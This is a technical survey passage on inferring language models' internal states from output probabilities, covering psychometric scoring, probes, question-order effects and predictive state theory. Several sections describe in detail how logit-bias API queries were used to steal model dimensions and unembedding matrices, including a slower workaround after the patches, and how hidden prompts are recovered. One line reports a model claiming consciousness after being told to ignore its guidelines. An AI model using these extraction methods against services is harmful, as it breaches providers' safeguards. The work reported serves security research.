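The completions are a more demanding test because the models had learned to output digits, not words for feelings. "I feel" now leads to "tired", which shows that training on one task affected another. But the depressed responses were written in a gloomy voice, so a model could learn to choose them by tone alone. It might then continue other sentences in the same tone without becoming more likely to withdraw or give up. When asked whether people were trying to harm it, the paranoid version complained that its boss was giving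 it the silent treatment. A language model has no boss, so the reply looks like the writing of a suspicious character. Milano and Marocco chose not to examine the hidden states, where fine-tuning can leave traces that don't appear in the model's answers.

### Scoring fixed replies

A researcher can score complete replies instead of single words, using replies that people have already linked to a trait. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight open-weight models, using a dataset of 104 real queries with five possible replies each. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking and filled in questionnaires about their values and personality. A reply counted as expressing benevolence, for example, if people who scored high on benevolence tended to identify with it.

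Song and colleagues calculated the log-probability that each model gave to each reply and averaged these over the replies linked to each of ten values and five personality traits. They then ranked the values and traits for each model and compared the rankings with those from the models' answers to four standard questionnaires.

Two questionnaires about values gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, and two about personality gave 0.77. The fixed replies had much lower correlations with the questionnaires, at 0.31 and 0.28 for values and 0.26 and 0.11 for personality. The agreement between questionnaires is somewhat inflated, because the shorter one in each pair is an abridged version of the longer one. The personality correlations are also unstable, since each is calculated over only five traits, and those for individual models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90.

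People's questionnaire answers did predict which of these replies they would identify with. Song and colleagues think models score consistently on questionnaires partly because the wording reveals what each item measures. To test this, they rewrote the items, changing "is talkative", for example, to a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The trait that an item measured explained 49 per cent of the variation in a model's scores on the original personality questionnaire, and 24 per cent after the rewriting. For values, the drop was smaller, from 53 to 43 per cent, and less certain.

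Among the fixed replies, the value a reply expressed explained about 4 per cent of the variation in log-probability, which is what random labels would give. Song and colleagues take this as evidence against stable dispositions in the models, but it may also reflect a weakness of the measure, because a reply's log-probability also depends on its length and wording. If length and wording account for most of the variation, the resulting ranking of values is mostly noise and can't correlate strongly with anything. Dividing by length did not close the gap with the questionnaires, but it does not correct for unusual wording.

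The scores do contain some signal, though. Song and colleagues also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, and the fixed-reply scores changed in similar ways across all four. The average cosine similarity between the changes was 0.78, where 1 means that the same values rose and fell in the same proportions. But within each model, these changes were unrelated to the changes on the values questionnaire (−0.10), so the two measures would lead to quite different descriptions of what the training did.

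Neither measure records what the models write when they generate replies freely. As a check, Song and colleagues sampled ten replies to each query from each model and ranked them by probability together with the five fixed ones. The most probable fixed reply typically ranked fourth of the fifteen, so the model could usually have plausibly written at least one of them. The study shows that questionnaire scores are a poor guide to which of several given replies a model assigns high probability. It does not show which measure better predicts the model's behaviour with users.

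### When a stock phrase enters a model

Shifts in word probabilities are easier to interpret when the training text is public, because a researcher can search it for their source. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) chose six possible next words in advance, including "feelings" and "access", for the sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have …". She tracked their probabilities through the training of OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters. She also turned ten statements about the model, such as "I am conscious", into questions and counted how often it affirmed or denied them.

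| | Before instruction tuning | After training on example dialogues | After training on preferred replies | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "feelings" | 0.0013 | 0.246 | 0.231 | 0.213 |
| Probability of "access" | 0.963 | 0.242 | 0.205 | 0.247 |
| Statements affirmed (%) | 30.0 | 25.2 | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| Statements denied (%) | 41.2 | 44.0 | 61.2 | 58.8 |

Before training on example dialogues, "access" was about 740 times as probable as "feelings". Afterwards the two were almost equal, a change of 6.6 in log-odds. The model had learned a stock phrase, so the change is not good evidence that it had come to regard itself as lacking feelings. "As an AI language model" occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the dialogues, compared with 0.28 in a corpus similar to the model's earlier training text. Šekrst therefore treats the probability as a sign of how well established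 the phrase is, not of what the model believes.

The next stage of training halved the affirmations and raised the denials from 44 to 61 per cent, but the probability of "feelings" barely moved. The probabilities of the six words changed a lot in the first stage, when the answers changed little, and hardly at all in the second, so a researcher who tracked only those words would have misjudged which stage changed the answers more.

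The answers depended on how Šekrst asked. The finished model produced denials of consciousness in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but claims of consciousness in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. When she removed the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the model's affirmation rate on the ten statements was 32.4 per cent, close to the 30.0 per cent before instruction tuning. Much of the training's effect therefore depended on the chat format. These models are very small by current standards, and larger ones with more training may give steadier answers.

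### Asking changes the state

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, asked eight models to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They calculated each rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by their renormalised probabilities. A model that puts 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 8 has a rating of 7.4, which is more precise than a single written digit.

They also trained a probe for each of the four conditions and applied it to the hidden states before and after the rating question, at every turn of 800 conversations. The question moved the typical probe score by 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved the scores just as far, although it had nothing to do with feelings. Some movement is expected because the network is about to produce a digit instead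 of an ordinary reply.

The ratings mostly followed the state after the question. Even among the combinations of model and condition with a clear positive relationship, the probe score before the question explained only 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings, while the score after it explained 13.6 per cent. Over ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the corresponding probe scores fell.

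Pushing the hidden states along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations, so the ratings depend on something the probes measure. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32. If a model's happiness rating rises after a cheerful story, the story may have changed the model's state, but the rating alone can't show which state the model is in, or whether it was in that state before anyone asked for the rating. Martorell and Bianchi found no improvement with model size between 1 and 27 billion parameters.

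### Question order and saturation

Context affects people's answers too. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50 per cent of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, but 57 per cent did when asked about Al Gore first. Gore's figure was 68 per cent when people were asked about him first and 60 per cent when they were asked about him second.

The share of people who gave different answers about the two men hardly changed. It was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. The QQ equality, short for "quantum question", states that this share should be the same in both orders:

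q = P(answers differ, A first) − P(answers differ, B first) = 0

Psychologists derived the QQ equality from a model of judgement that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites work that found the equality to hold closely in 72 human datasets, most of them from national surveys.

The equality doesn't require anything quantum. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer the second question as if they had been asked it alone. If a is the probability of saying yes to A alone and b the probability for B alone, the answers differ with probability

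(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

Swapping a and b doesn't change the probability that the two answers differ, so q is zero. With a = 0.5, b = 0.7 and r = 0.2, the answers differ 40 per cent of the time in either order. But asking A second instead of first raises its share of yes answers from 50 to 54 per cent, and asking B second lowers its share from 70 to 66 per cent.

Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 18 pairs of questions. He asked the first question and recorded the probabilities of the two answer labels. He then entered each answer separately as the model's reply, asked the second question and recorded the probabilities again. Multiplying the first answer's probability by the second's gives the probability of each pair of answers. By a threshold set in advance, 5 question pairs satisfied the equality and 13 violated it.

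The technical checks all passed, and almost no probability fell outside the two labels. But 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, which Kang defines as one answer having a probability above 0.99 at more than half of the measured positions. Asking the model to answer as a survey respondent didn't help much, since 7 of the 8 pairs he tested this way were saturated.

Saturation hides small effects and exaggerates others. A shift of 2 in log-odds moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but it moves 0.999 only to about 0.9999. In the other direction, repeated pushes of the same size seem to do nothing and then reverse the answer:

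| Total shift in log-odds | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.948 | 0.712 | 0.251 | 0.043 |

The first push, from 0 to −2, changes the probability by 0.006, and the fourth, from −6 to −8, changes it by 0.46. A researcher who measured only one of these two pushes would report either no effect of context or a large one, depending on which they measured.

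A saturated model can satisfy the QQ equality for trivial reasons. If it always answers no to both questions, its two answers never differ from each other in either order, and q is zero. For one of Kang's pairs, the model answered yes to both questions with probability 0.387 in one order and no to both with probability 0.613. In the other order, it always answered no to both. The two answers matched in both orders, so the model passed the test, even though changing the order removed every yes. Apparent violations can be equally uninformative. If changing the order reverses one near-certain answer, q can jump almost to 1 or −1. For one pair, q went from −0.01 to −1.00 when Kang changed the instructions.

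Kang also swapped the labels A and B on the 13 pairs that used them. The verdict changed for 4 of these, and one pair went from −0.56 to +0.92. The average of those two values is +0.18, which looks like a modest violation but is far from both values. He concludes that we can't tell from the results how the model forms its answers, and recommends checking for saturation before any such analysis. He tested only one small model, so it's unclear how common the problem is.

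### Sentences that should not matter

Order effects are at least familiar from human surveys. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, studied context that gives a model no reason to change its answer. They showed five models sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one in which a mechanic tells a customer that ___ has finished a repair, and asked whether "he" or "she" belonged in the blank. In some versions, an earlier sentence used "his" or "her" for the customer, which doesn't indicate the mechanic's gender. They estimated each pronoun's probability by sampling many answers.

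The customer's pronoun strongly affected which pronoun the models chose for the mechanic, usually shifting the choice towards the same gender. Without the extra sentence about the customer, four of the five models tended to choose "she" more often for roles that people consider feminine. With it, these correlations weakened or disappeared, though a weaker one remained in Llama after a masculine pronoun. A researcher could therefore find a gender stereotype using the bare sentence, but fail to find it after adding one sentence about someone else.

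Kumar and colleagues also found that unrelated sentences with no pronouns changed the answers, though by less than the customer's pronoun did in every model except Llama. An effect of context therefore needs to be larger than the effect of an arbitrary sentence before it can be attributed to the content of that context.

Copying the nearest pronoun would explain much of this. To look for effects beyond copying, the researchers tested statistically whether the answers fit a fixed tendency for each sentence, shifted up or down by the added pronoun. In 19 to 52 per cent of sentence pairs, depending on the model, they didn't fit, so no simple correction for the pronoun would recover a stable bias. But these percentages count a pair if it failed with either order of the options "he" and "she", and the order mattered a lot. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT model, more than a quarter of pairs failed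 in one order and only 3 per cent in the other. The study didn't include a comparison with people, who may also be swayed by the irrelevant pronoun.

### Controls for interpreting a shift

Most of these problems have a practical remedy. A stronger version of the depression experiment would first need more prompts, including paraphrases that keep the meaning of "I feel" but change the words around it. With ten openings, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence for Qwen was 1.10, give or take 0.51. Forty openings that varied as much would reduce the margin to about 0.23. Some prompts should also begin with an irrelevant sentence, to show how much the probabilities move when nothing relevant has changed.

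A second word list, written by someone who hasn't seen the first results, would test whether the effect depends on a few words. If the first list has "tired", "alone" and "sad", the second might have "bleak", "hopeless" and "empty". Neither should contain words that are common in the training scenarios, since the model may just have learned to repeat them. The effect Li and colleagues measured varied almost threefold between word pairs, so two lists may well give different results.

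Neutral words that fit the same sentences, such as "warm" and "full", show whether the mood words moved more than the rest. If "grateful" falls from 0.40 to 0.04 and the other words keep their relative probabilities, each of them, including "tired", becomes 1.6 times as probable. "Tired" actually became at least four times as probable, rising to 0.08 from at most 0.02, the probability of the healthy version's third most probable word. The log-odds of "tired" against neutral words would show this extra rise directly, and would also reveal shifts that saturation hides. The researcher should report probabilities alongside the log-odds to show whether the words are common enough to matter.

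Matched fine-tuning on unrelated data shows how much of a shift comes from fine-tuning itself. Milano and Marocco's version trained on random choices partly does this, but random choices teach a model that no response is better than another, while depressed choices follow a rule. A closer match would use the same scenarios, format and number of training steps, with a consistent rule unrelated to mood, such as always choosing the longest response. If that version also moved from "grateful" to "tired", the depressed content of the training could not be the cause.

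These controls all measure words, so none of them can separate a gloomy disposition from a gloomy style. Separating the two takes a test of behaviour that doesn't depend on the listed words. The researcher could ask each version of the model to plan a free weekend for someone and count the outings, or give it a hard puzzle with unlimited attempts and record when it stops trying. A model that has learned to withdraw should plan fewer outings, even if it describes them cheerfully, while one that has only picked up a gloomy tone should plan as many as before.

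## How much of the hidden state do a few hundred probabilities determine?

Two hidden states can differ even if they give every listed token the same probability. How much they can differ is largely a matter of arithmetic, because the model computes the whole next-token distribution from one hidden-state vector, h, by a simple formula. In a typical large model, the probabilities of three hundred tokens leave most of h undetermined. Whether this matters in practice depends on how much real hidden states vary, which is harder to find out.

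### Counting the constraints

The log-odds of two tokens equal the difference between their logits, so

log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j)·h

(If the model adds a learned constant to each logit, the equation also includes the difference between the two constants, which is the same for every h.) This single linear equation fixes the component of h along w_i − w_j and gives no information about perpendicular directions.

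With K tokens, comparing the first with each of the others gives K − 1 equations. Every other ratio follows from these by subtraction. If K is 300 and h has 4,096 dimensions, the 299 equations leave at least 3,797 directions free. The renormalised shares carry the same information as these ratios. Recording the absolute probabilities adds one more equation, for the covered mass, but this equation is nonlinear and depends on the logits of all the unlisted tokens.

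To see what each equation does, suppose h has three dimensions and the vocabulary has four tokens. Their rows are (1, 0, 0) for "walk", (0, 1, 0) for "take", (0, 0, 1) for "sleep" and (0, 0, 0) for "call". The logits are then the three numbers in h, followed by zero. The readout covers only "walk" and "take".

| Hidden state | walk | take | sleep | call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
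| (2, 1, 3) | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.644 | 0.032 |
| (3, 2, 1.49) | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.135 | 0.030 |

"Walk" is 2.72 times as probable as "take" in all three states. The states with this ratio form a plane, on which the first number exceeds the second by one. The absolute probabilities rule out the second state but not the third, because they only narrow the plane to a curve. (The example leaves out the final normalisation, which fixes the length of h. That is one more equation, which matters a great deal in three dimensions and hardly at all in 4,096.)

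The readout therefore gives the hidden state's exact components along some directions but no information about the rest. If the network encoded a property along a random direction, on average only about 7 per cent of that direction's squared length (299/4,096) would lie within the span of the measured ones. Real properties are not encoded along random directions, and whatever makes a model write gloomy words probably lies close to the rows for those words. The limited coverage is thus a much stronger objection to using a list of mood words to conclude that two states are alike in general than to using it to compare their mood.

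### Recovering the final hidden state from all the logits

The limit comes from the length of the list. In the example, adding the probabilities of "sleep" and "call" gives three independent ratios, which is enough to solve for all of h. Real vocabularies are also large enough to determine h. LLaMA 7B, a model from 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 dimensions, so someone who knows W could calculate h from the probabilities of 4,097 well-chosen tokens.

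*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without W, the same probabilities still give A·h, where A is an unknown matrix that is the same for every prompt. A linear probe trained on A·h can work as well as one trained on h, because its weights can absorb A.

The tokens have to be well chosen. Nazir and colleagues got better results from D + 100 random tokens, where D is the number of dimensions, than from the first D tokens in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first D had nearly dependent rows. A list of mood words may be worse. If "sad" and "unhappy" have almost the same row, the ratio of their probabilities barely changes with h, and rounding can hide the change. Three hundred similar words may therefore give far fewer than 299 usable equations.

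Two teams used the same algebra in 2024 to learn about commercial models from the outside. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, sent a model many random prompts, worked out the logits for each and stacked them in a table. At first, each new row is independent of the earlier ones. Once there are as many rows as h has dimensions, every further row is a combination of earlier ones, so the number of independent rows reveals the model's hidden size. (Rounding blurs the boundary, so in practice they looked for a sharp drop in the table's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each direction.)

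Carlini et al. (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found that the hidden state has 1,024 dimensions in OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 in babbage. They recovered both unembedding matrices, up to a linear map, for less than $20. OpenAI confirmed that their figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo was also right but asked them not to publish it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension at about 4,096.

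Carlini and colleagues point out that a subset of the vocabulary is enough to find the hidden size, provided it has more tokens than h has dimensions. A table with 300 columns can't have more than 300 independent rows, so with a diagnostic vocabulary of 300 tokens, the estimated hidden size would be 300 for both ada and babbage.

Finlayson and colleagues also used the restriction to fill in missing probabilities. Once an outsider has enough complete distributions to span the model's outputs, about D probabilities from a new prompt determine all the others. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and D = 4,096, this cuts the number of requests per full distribution from about 25,000 to about 800.

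These attacks needed full logits, but the services returned only the top few log-probabilities. The services also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding a large bias to four tokens pushes them into the top five, alongside the token that would normally have ranked first. Subtracting the bias then gives the log ratios of their true probabilities to that token's, and the attacker repeats this with the next four tokens. After Carlini and colleagues reported this, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. But in 2025 Nazir and colleagues described a slower method for OpenAI's API, which raises the bias on one token by trial and error until that token becomes the most likely.

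### One position, after the last layer

Even an exact h is a small part of what the network has computed. The usual final normalisation divides the vector by its overall size, so vectors that differ only in length produce the same h and the same probabilities.

The probabilities also leave out the hidden states at earlier positions, which later tokens will depend on. Nazir and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the distributions that Llama 2 Chat produced after it. The network recovered 24.3 per cent of prompts exactly from the first distribution alone. A version trained on 32 steps of output recovered 51.1 per cent when given 64 steps, so later steps evidently made parts of the prompt easier to recover.

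The first distribution may still have contained enough information to recover the other prompts. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the task, also used a single distribution and recovered 17.0 per cent in the same comparison. The newer method recovered more at one step without any extra information about the prompt, so a better network might recover still more.

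Going back through the layers is harder than inverting W. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack past the last layer, because the layers below it are nonlinear. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, gives a reason in a toy network with 64 dimensions, whose inputs varied along only eight of them. One weight matrix below the last layer had 2,048 entries. The part that acts on the unused directions, which accounts for 1,792 of them, could change freely without altering any output beyond rounding. Adding two neurons that cancelled each other out also changed nothing. If "state" means the weights, two checkpoints can therefore differ substantially and still give the same full distribution for every possible input.

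### Whether real hidden states fill the space

The count of free directions is based on the assumption that h can take any value. If the states that occur varied along only fifty linear directions, the probabilities of three hundred tokens could be more than enough to tell them apart.

The 2024 measurements make such a simple picture unlikely, at least across random prompts. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small used 757 of its 768 dimensions, and their measurement for every larger open model they tested was within about two dimensions of the true size. But a set of points can spread across many dimensions even if a few numbers are enough to identify each point. A circle, for example, spans two dimensions, but one number, the angle, identifies any point on it.

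In another of Khilar's toy networks, eight numbers generated hidden states that spanned 40 dimensions, but the states close to any one state varied along only seven or eight. Whitney's embedding theorem implies that almost any 17 linear measurements (twice eight plus one) can distinguish all the points on a smooth, bounded eight-dimensional surface. By the same reasoning, a few hundred log ratios could be enough to identify a state among those that actually occur, even if they don't determine an arbitrary state along thousands of directions.

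However, the theorem assumes exact measurements, and two distant points on the surface may give ratios that differ by less than the rounding error. The researcher would also have to know the surface to recover h from the ratios. Khilar's evidence for a low-dimensional surface comes only from toy networks built to have one.

Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, tried to make language models produce chosen next-token distributions by tuning a prompt made of arbitrary vectors. They often failed with random targets, particularly ones that were neither very concentrated nor very even, but came much closer when a language model had produced the target. The distributions that models produce are evidently unlike random ones, but the experiment doesn't measure how many dimensions they occupy.

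### Compact outputs and similar states

*The Geometry of Language Model Logits* seems at first to show that a few hundred numbers are enough. In it, Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026) sorted each model's logits from largest to smallest and found that they fall almost on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank:

z_(r) ≈ μ − α log r

Here z_(r) is the r-th largest logit. The method keeps the top 500 logits exactly, fits μ and α to them, and uses the fitted line to estimate the remaining logits. Across 39,520 contexts and four models, the rebuilt distribution had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.008 from the real one.

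They rebuilt the ranked distribution, but without identifying the tokens below rank 500. The line gives the approximate logit of the token ranked 5,000th, but that token could be "gloomy" or a fragment of Russian, and the two would imply different hidden states. The fitted numbers also come from the same 500 logits, so they add no new equations for h. Narashiman and colleagues found that random numbers from a bell curve, once sorted, fit a straight line about equally well, so the line isn't a sign that the network's states are simple. Training mainly changed the slope, which rose from about 0.2 to between 1.4 and 1.7.

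*How Much Internal Structure Leaks Through a Language Model's Outputs?* uses three statistics of GPT-2's output, including its entropy, to predict the first principal component of the hidden states, the single direction along which they vary most. The rank correlation was 0.36 at the earliest layer and 0.65 near the end of the network. The post concludes that about 40 per cent of the variance in the model's "internal representational structure" is recoverable, but that figure is the square of a rank correlation for one direction out of 768. The experiment covered only 100 short texts, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against work written with a language model's help. At most, the results suggest that late layers are more closely tied to the output than early ones, as one would expect.

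Busigin and Pinter (2026) provide better evidence on that point in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took words that a model normally processes as one token and split each into two. For each word, they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states after the whole and split versions, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two next-token distributions. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 7B predicted much the same continuations as for the whole word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model seemed to treat the "d" as the start of a new word and predicted "raft" and "iet".

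In all twelve models tested, the cosine similarity between hidden states tracked output divergence most closely at about 95 per cent of the network's depth. In Llama 2 7B, the rank correlation at the second-to-last layer was −0.86, so more similar states went with smaller divergences. The relationship weakened sharply at the last layer, even though the output is computed directly from that layer's hidden state. That state must still contain the information that determines the output, so the drop must come from how cosine similarity measures closeness. It weights all directions equally, whereas the unembedding matrix responds strongly to some and weakly to others.

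The correlation also does not guarantee that a given pair with similar hidden states will have the same top token. In the fifth of splits with the most similar hidden states (average similarity 0.97), the two versions' top tokens differed 22 per cent of the time. These inputs were single words without surrounding text, so the states had little else to differ in.

### Predicting what is in a picture from the logits

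Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, compared logits with hidden states as sources of the same information. They showed three vision-language models a picture of several simple objects and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained, for example, a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to predict properties of the picture from either the hidden states or the logits at the first token of the reply. For the logits, they used the same tokens for every picture, as in a diagnostic vocabulary, choosing those whose logits reached the highest values anywhere in the training data. They ran a similar test on photographs.

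The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three rows show accuracy, and the last shows the average error in a count, where lower is better.

| Property | Guessing | Two logits | About 500 logits | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in the question | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Size of the object in the question | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Whether a photograph includes a person, when the question is about something else | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
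| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 1.78 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Two logits, in practice those for "yes" and "no", contained almost nothing about these properties. About 500 logits contained nearly as much as the hidden states at the best layer. The question sometimes named the object's colour or size, but the probes could also predict unmentioned properties, though less accurately. The logits did worse on the other objects in the simple pictures. For two of the four properties tested, 500 logits did no better, or barely better, than guessing, while the hidden states reached about 0.66.

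These results support the idea that the hidden states that occur in practice vary in fewer ways than their dimensions allow, at least within a narrow set of inputs. Every prompt asked the same kind of question about the same kind of picture, so most of what can vary in a language model's hidden state stayed fixed. The 500 tokens were also the ones with the highest logits on this task, and a list of mood words would probably have predicted a sphere's colour less accurately.

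When Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated an API that returns only the top 20 tokens, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.48 on colour and from 0.92 to 0.58 on detecting a person in a photograph. The probes also depend on labelled examples. In a check on two of the tasks, they beat guessing with as few as 100 training examples but kept improving up to about 5,000. Without labelled pictures, a researcher who has the logits cannot tell which combination of them indicates a blue sphere.

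## Do contexts with the same readout lead to the same later behaviour?

Suppose one copy of a model is given the text "The password is heron" and another is given "The password is tulip", and the user then asks both for a joke in the same words. Both copies may give "Why" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, and their full next-token distributions may match to several decimal places. Their greedy completions may match too, though each shows only one possible continuation. When the user later asks for the password, the first copy outputs "heron" and the second outputs "tulip".

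The password need not be in the final hidden state at the end of the joke request, because the model can read it from the key-value cache when a later question asks for it. Probabilities over K tokens give only K − 1 independent ratios, but even a researcher who recovered the whole hidden state might not find the password there, in which case the contexts would differ only in later output.

### Describing a state by its predictions

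*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2004) defines the state of a system as a set of predictions about its future. The theory covers any system that produces observations one step at a time, possibly in response to actions. A test is a sequence of actions paired with a sequence of observations. Its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if someone carries out those actions. With a chatbot, the user's messages could be the actions and the model's replies the observations. "Ask for the password and get 'heron'" is then a test, with a probability near one in the first conversation and near zero in the second.

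Let p(t|h) be the probability of test t after history h, where a history is everything that has happened so far. These probabilities form a table with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible test. If two histories have identical rows, no experiment can tell them apart, and they count as the same state.

The table is infinite, but most of it may be redundant. Its rank is the largest number of columns of which none is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is a finite number k, some set of k columns, the core tests, gives all the rest:

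p(t|h) = Σ m_i(t) × p(q_i|h)

Here q_i is the i-th core test, and the weights m_i(t) depend on the test but not on the history. The probabilities of the k core tests are then a complete description of the state. They are also enough to work out the next state. After a new observation o, the probability of core test q_i becomes

p(q_i | h, o) = p(o, then q_i | h) / p(o | h)

The numerator and the denominator are both probabilities of tests, so we can compute them from the probabilities of the core tests. If there are actions, o stands for an action and the observation that follows it. Singh and colleagues prove that k core tests suffice exactly when the rank is k. A system driven by k hidden conditions has a rank of at most k.

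One of their examples has five positions in a row. An action called "float" moves the system one place left or right at random and always produces a 0, so its result can't distinguish any two states. An action called "reset" moves the system to the far right and produces a 1 only if it was already there. The probability of getting a 1 from a reset can distinguish some states. Starting from the far right, it is 1 at first, 0.5 after one or two floats, and 0.375 after three or four. The system has five core tests, such as resetting immediately and resetting after one, two, three or four floats.

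Other rules for combining tests may need fewer of them than weighted sums do. In the float example, each value of the reset probability after the first occurs twice in a row, so "reset now" and "float, then reset" together show how many floats there have been, which determines every other prediction. Singh and colleagues also describe a ring of bits with only one bit visible. With ten bits, weighted sums need 1,024 core tests, but a nonlinear rule needs 11. A few hundred numbers could therefore in principle describe a very complicated state if they came from the right tests.

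A diagnostic vocabulary tests only whether a particular token comes next, with no user message in between. If the probability of getting "heron" after asking for the password is not a function of those next-token probabilities, adding more tokens to the list won't make it one. A single question can also miss differences between contexts. For example, asking for the password won't reveal that two conversations contain different names for the user. Singh and colleagues construct a four-state system that shows the same problem. It moves at random from a starting state to one of the other three, and the next action returns it to the start. One action can't distinguish the second of those three states from the third, and another can't distinguish the first from the third. No single sequence of actions distinguishes all three, however long it is, because after the first action the system is back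 at the start and later actions reveal nothing about where it was.

### Two random bits and their XOR

A process with only two tokens, 0 and 1, illustrates the problem. It produces two random bits, then their XOR (0 if they are equal, 1 if they differ), and repeats with two new random bits. A typical run is 011, 110, 000.

Suppose an observer knows where each group of three begins and has just seen its first bit. The next bit is random whatever the first one was, so the next-token distribution is 50/50 in both cases. The probabilities of the next two bits are quite different:

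| Next two bits | After a first bit of 0 | After a first bit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The test "0 then 0" completely separates the two states, which no one-token readout can do, even though the readout here covers the entire vocabulary and therefore all the probability mass.

An observer who starts reading in the middle also has to work out which bits are the XORs. The observer's belief state is the set of probabilities over the hidden conditions of the process, given the bits so far. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a simpler process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. At first, each of the three is equally likely to come next. If the observer sees a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random bit, because a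 random bit is 1 only half the time. The next bit is therefore random with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a 0 follows, Bayes' rule makes the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely to come next, so the next bit is 50/50.

If the observer had instead seen a 0 and then a 1, the 1 could only have been the fixed one, so the next bit would be random and again 50/50. The two belief states give the same next-token prediction, but the probability that the next two bits are 0 and then 1 is 0.5 in the first state and 0 in the second.

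The XOR process has 36 belief states, each a set of probabilities over five hidden conditions. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next bit of this process. The network had four layers, with 64 numbers per position in each, and took up to ten tokens as input. They then looked for a linear map from its activations to the belief state that an ideal observer would have after seeing the same bits.

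The map to the belief states worked only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all the layers. The last layer represented the belief states poorly, because it only has to supply the next-token prediction and states with the same prediction can merge there. Recovering the final hidden state perfectly from the logits would therefore still have missed most of the belief-state structure. When they instead trained the network on a process whose belief states differ in their next-token predictions, the belief states remained visible in the last layer.

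The distances between the network's representations of the 36 belief states closely matched the distances between the belief states themselves (R² = 0.95), but not the distances between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Part of the 0.95 comes from fitting the map to reproduce the belief states. But no map could separate histories that the network represented identically, and the fit improved during training as the network's predictions improved.

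The network learned only to predict the next token, but it can't get the XOR right unless the first bit is still available two steps later. More generally, any difference between two possible futures will eventually become a difference in some next token. A recurrent network carries everything forward in one vector, so an optimal recurrent predictor must keep all the information relevant to the future in that vector. The argument is less clear for a transformer, which can look back at earlier positions, and Shai and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that their results support.

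Even if two contexts always led to the same later behaviour, that would not show how the network arranges the information. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR task perfectly without arranging the belief states linearly. The processes they studied had only three to five hidden conditions. An equivalent description of ordinary language would need more dimensions than a network has, so a language model would have to compress it, and nobody knows what it would discard.

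### Why no rule can repair a readout that is too small

Dixon (2026), in *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus*, gives the condition for predicting a readout's next value exactly from its current value and the text that comes next. A rule for doing this exists if and only if any two contexts with the same readout still have the same readout as each other after the same text is added to both.

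The proof that nothing else will do is short. Let contexts a and b both have readout r, and suppose that adding the same text changes their readouts to r_a and r_b. A rule that uses only r and the added text must give the same prediction, g, for both. By the triangle inequality,

d(r_a, r_b) ≤ d(r_a, g) + d(g, r_b)

where d is the distance between two readouts. At least one of the two errors on the right is therefore at least half the distance on the left.

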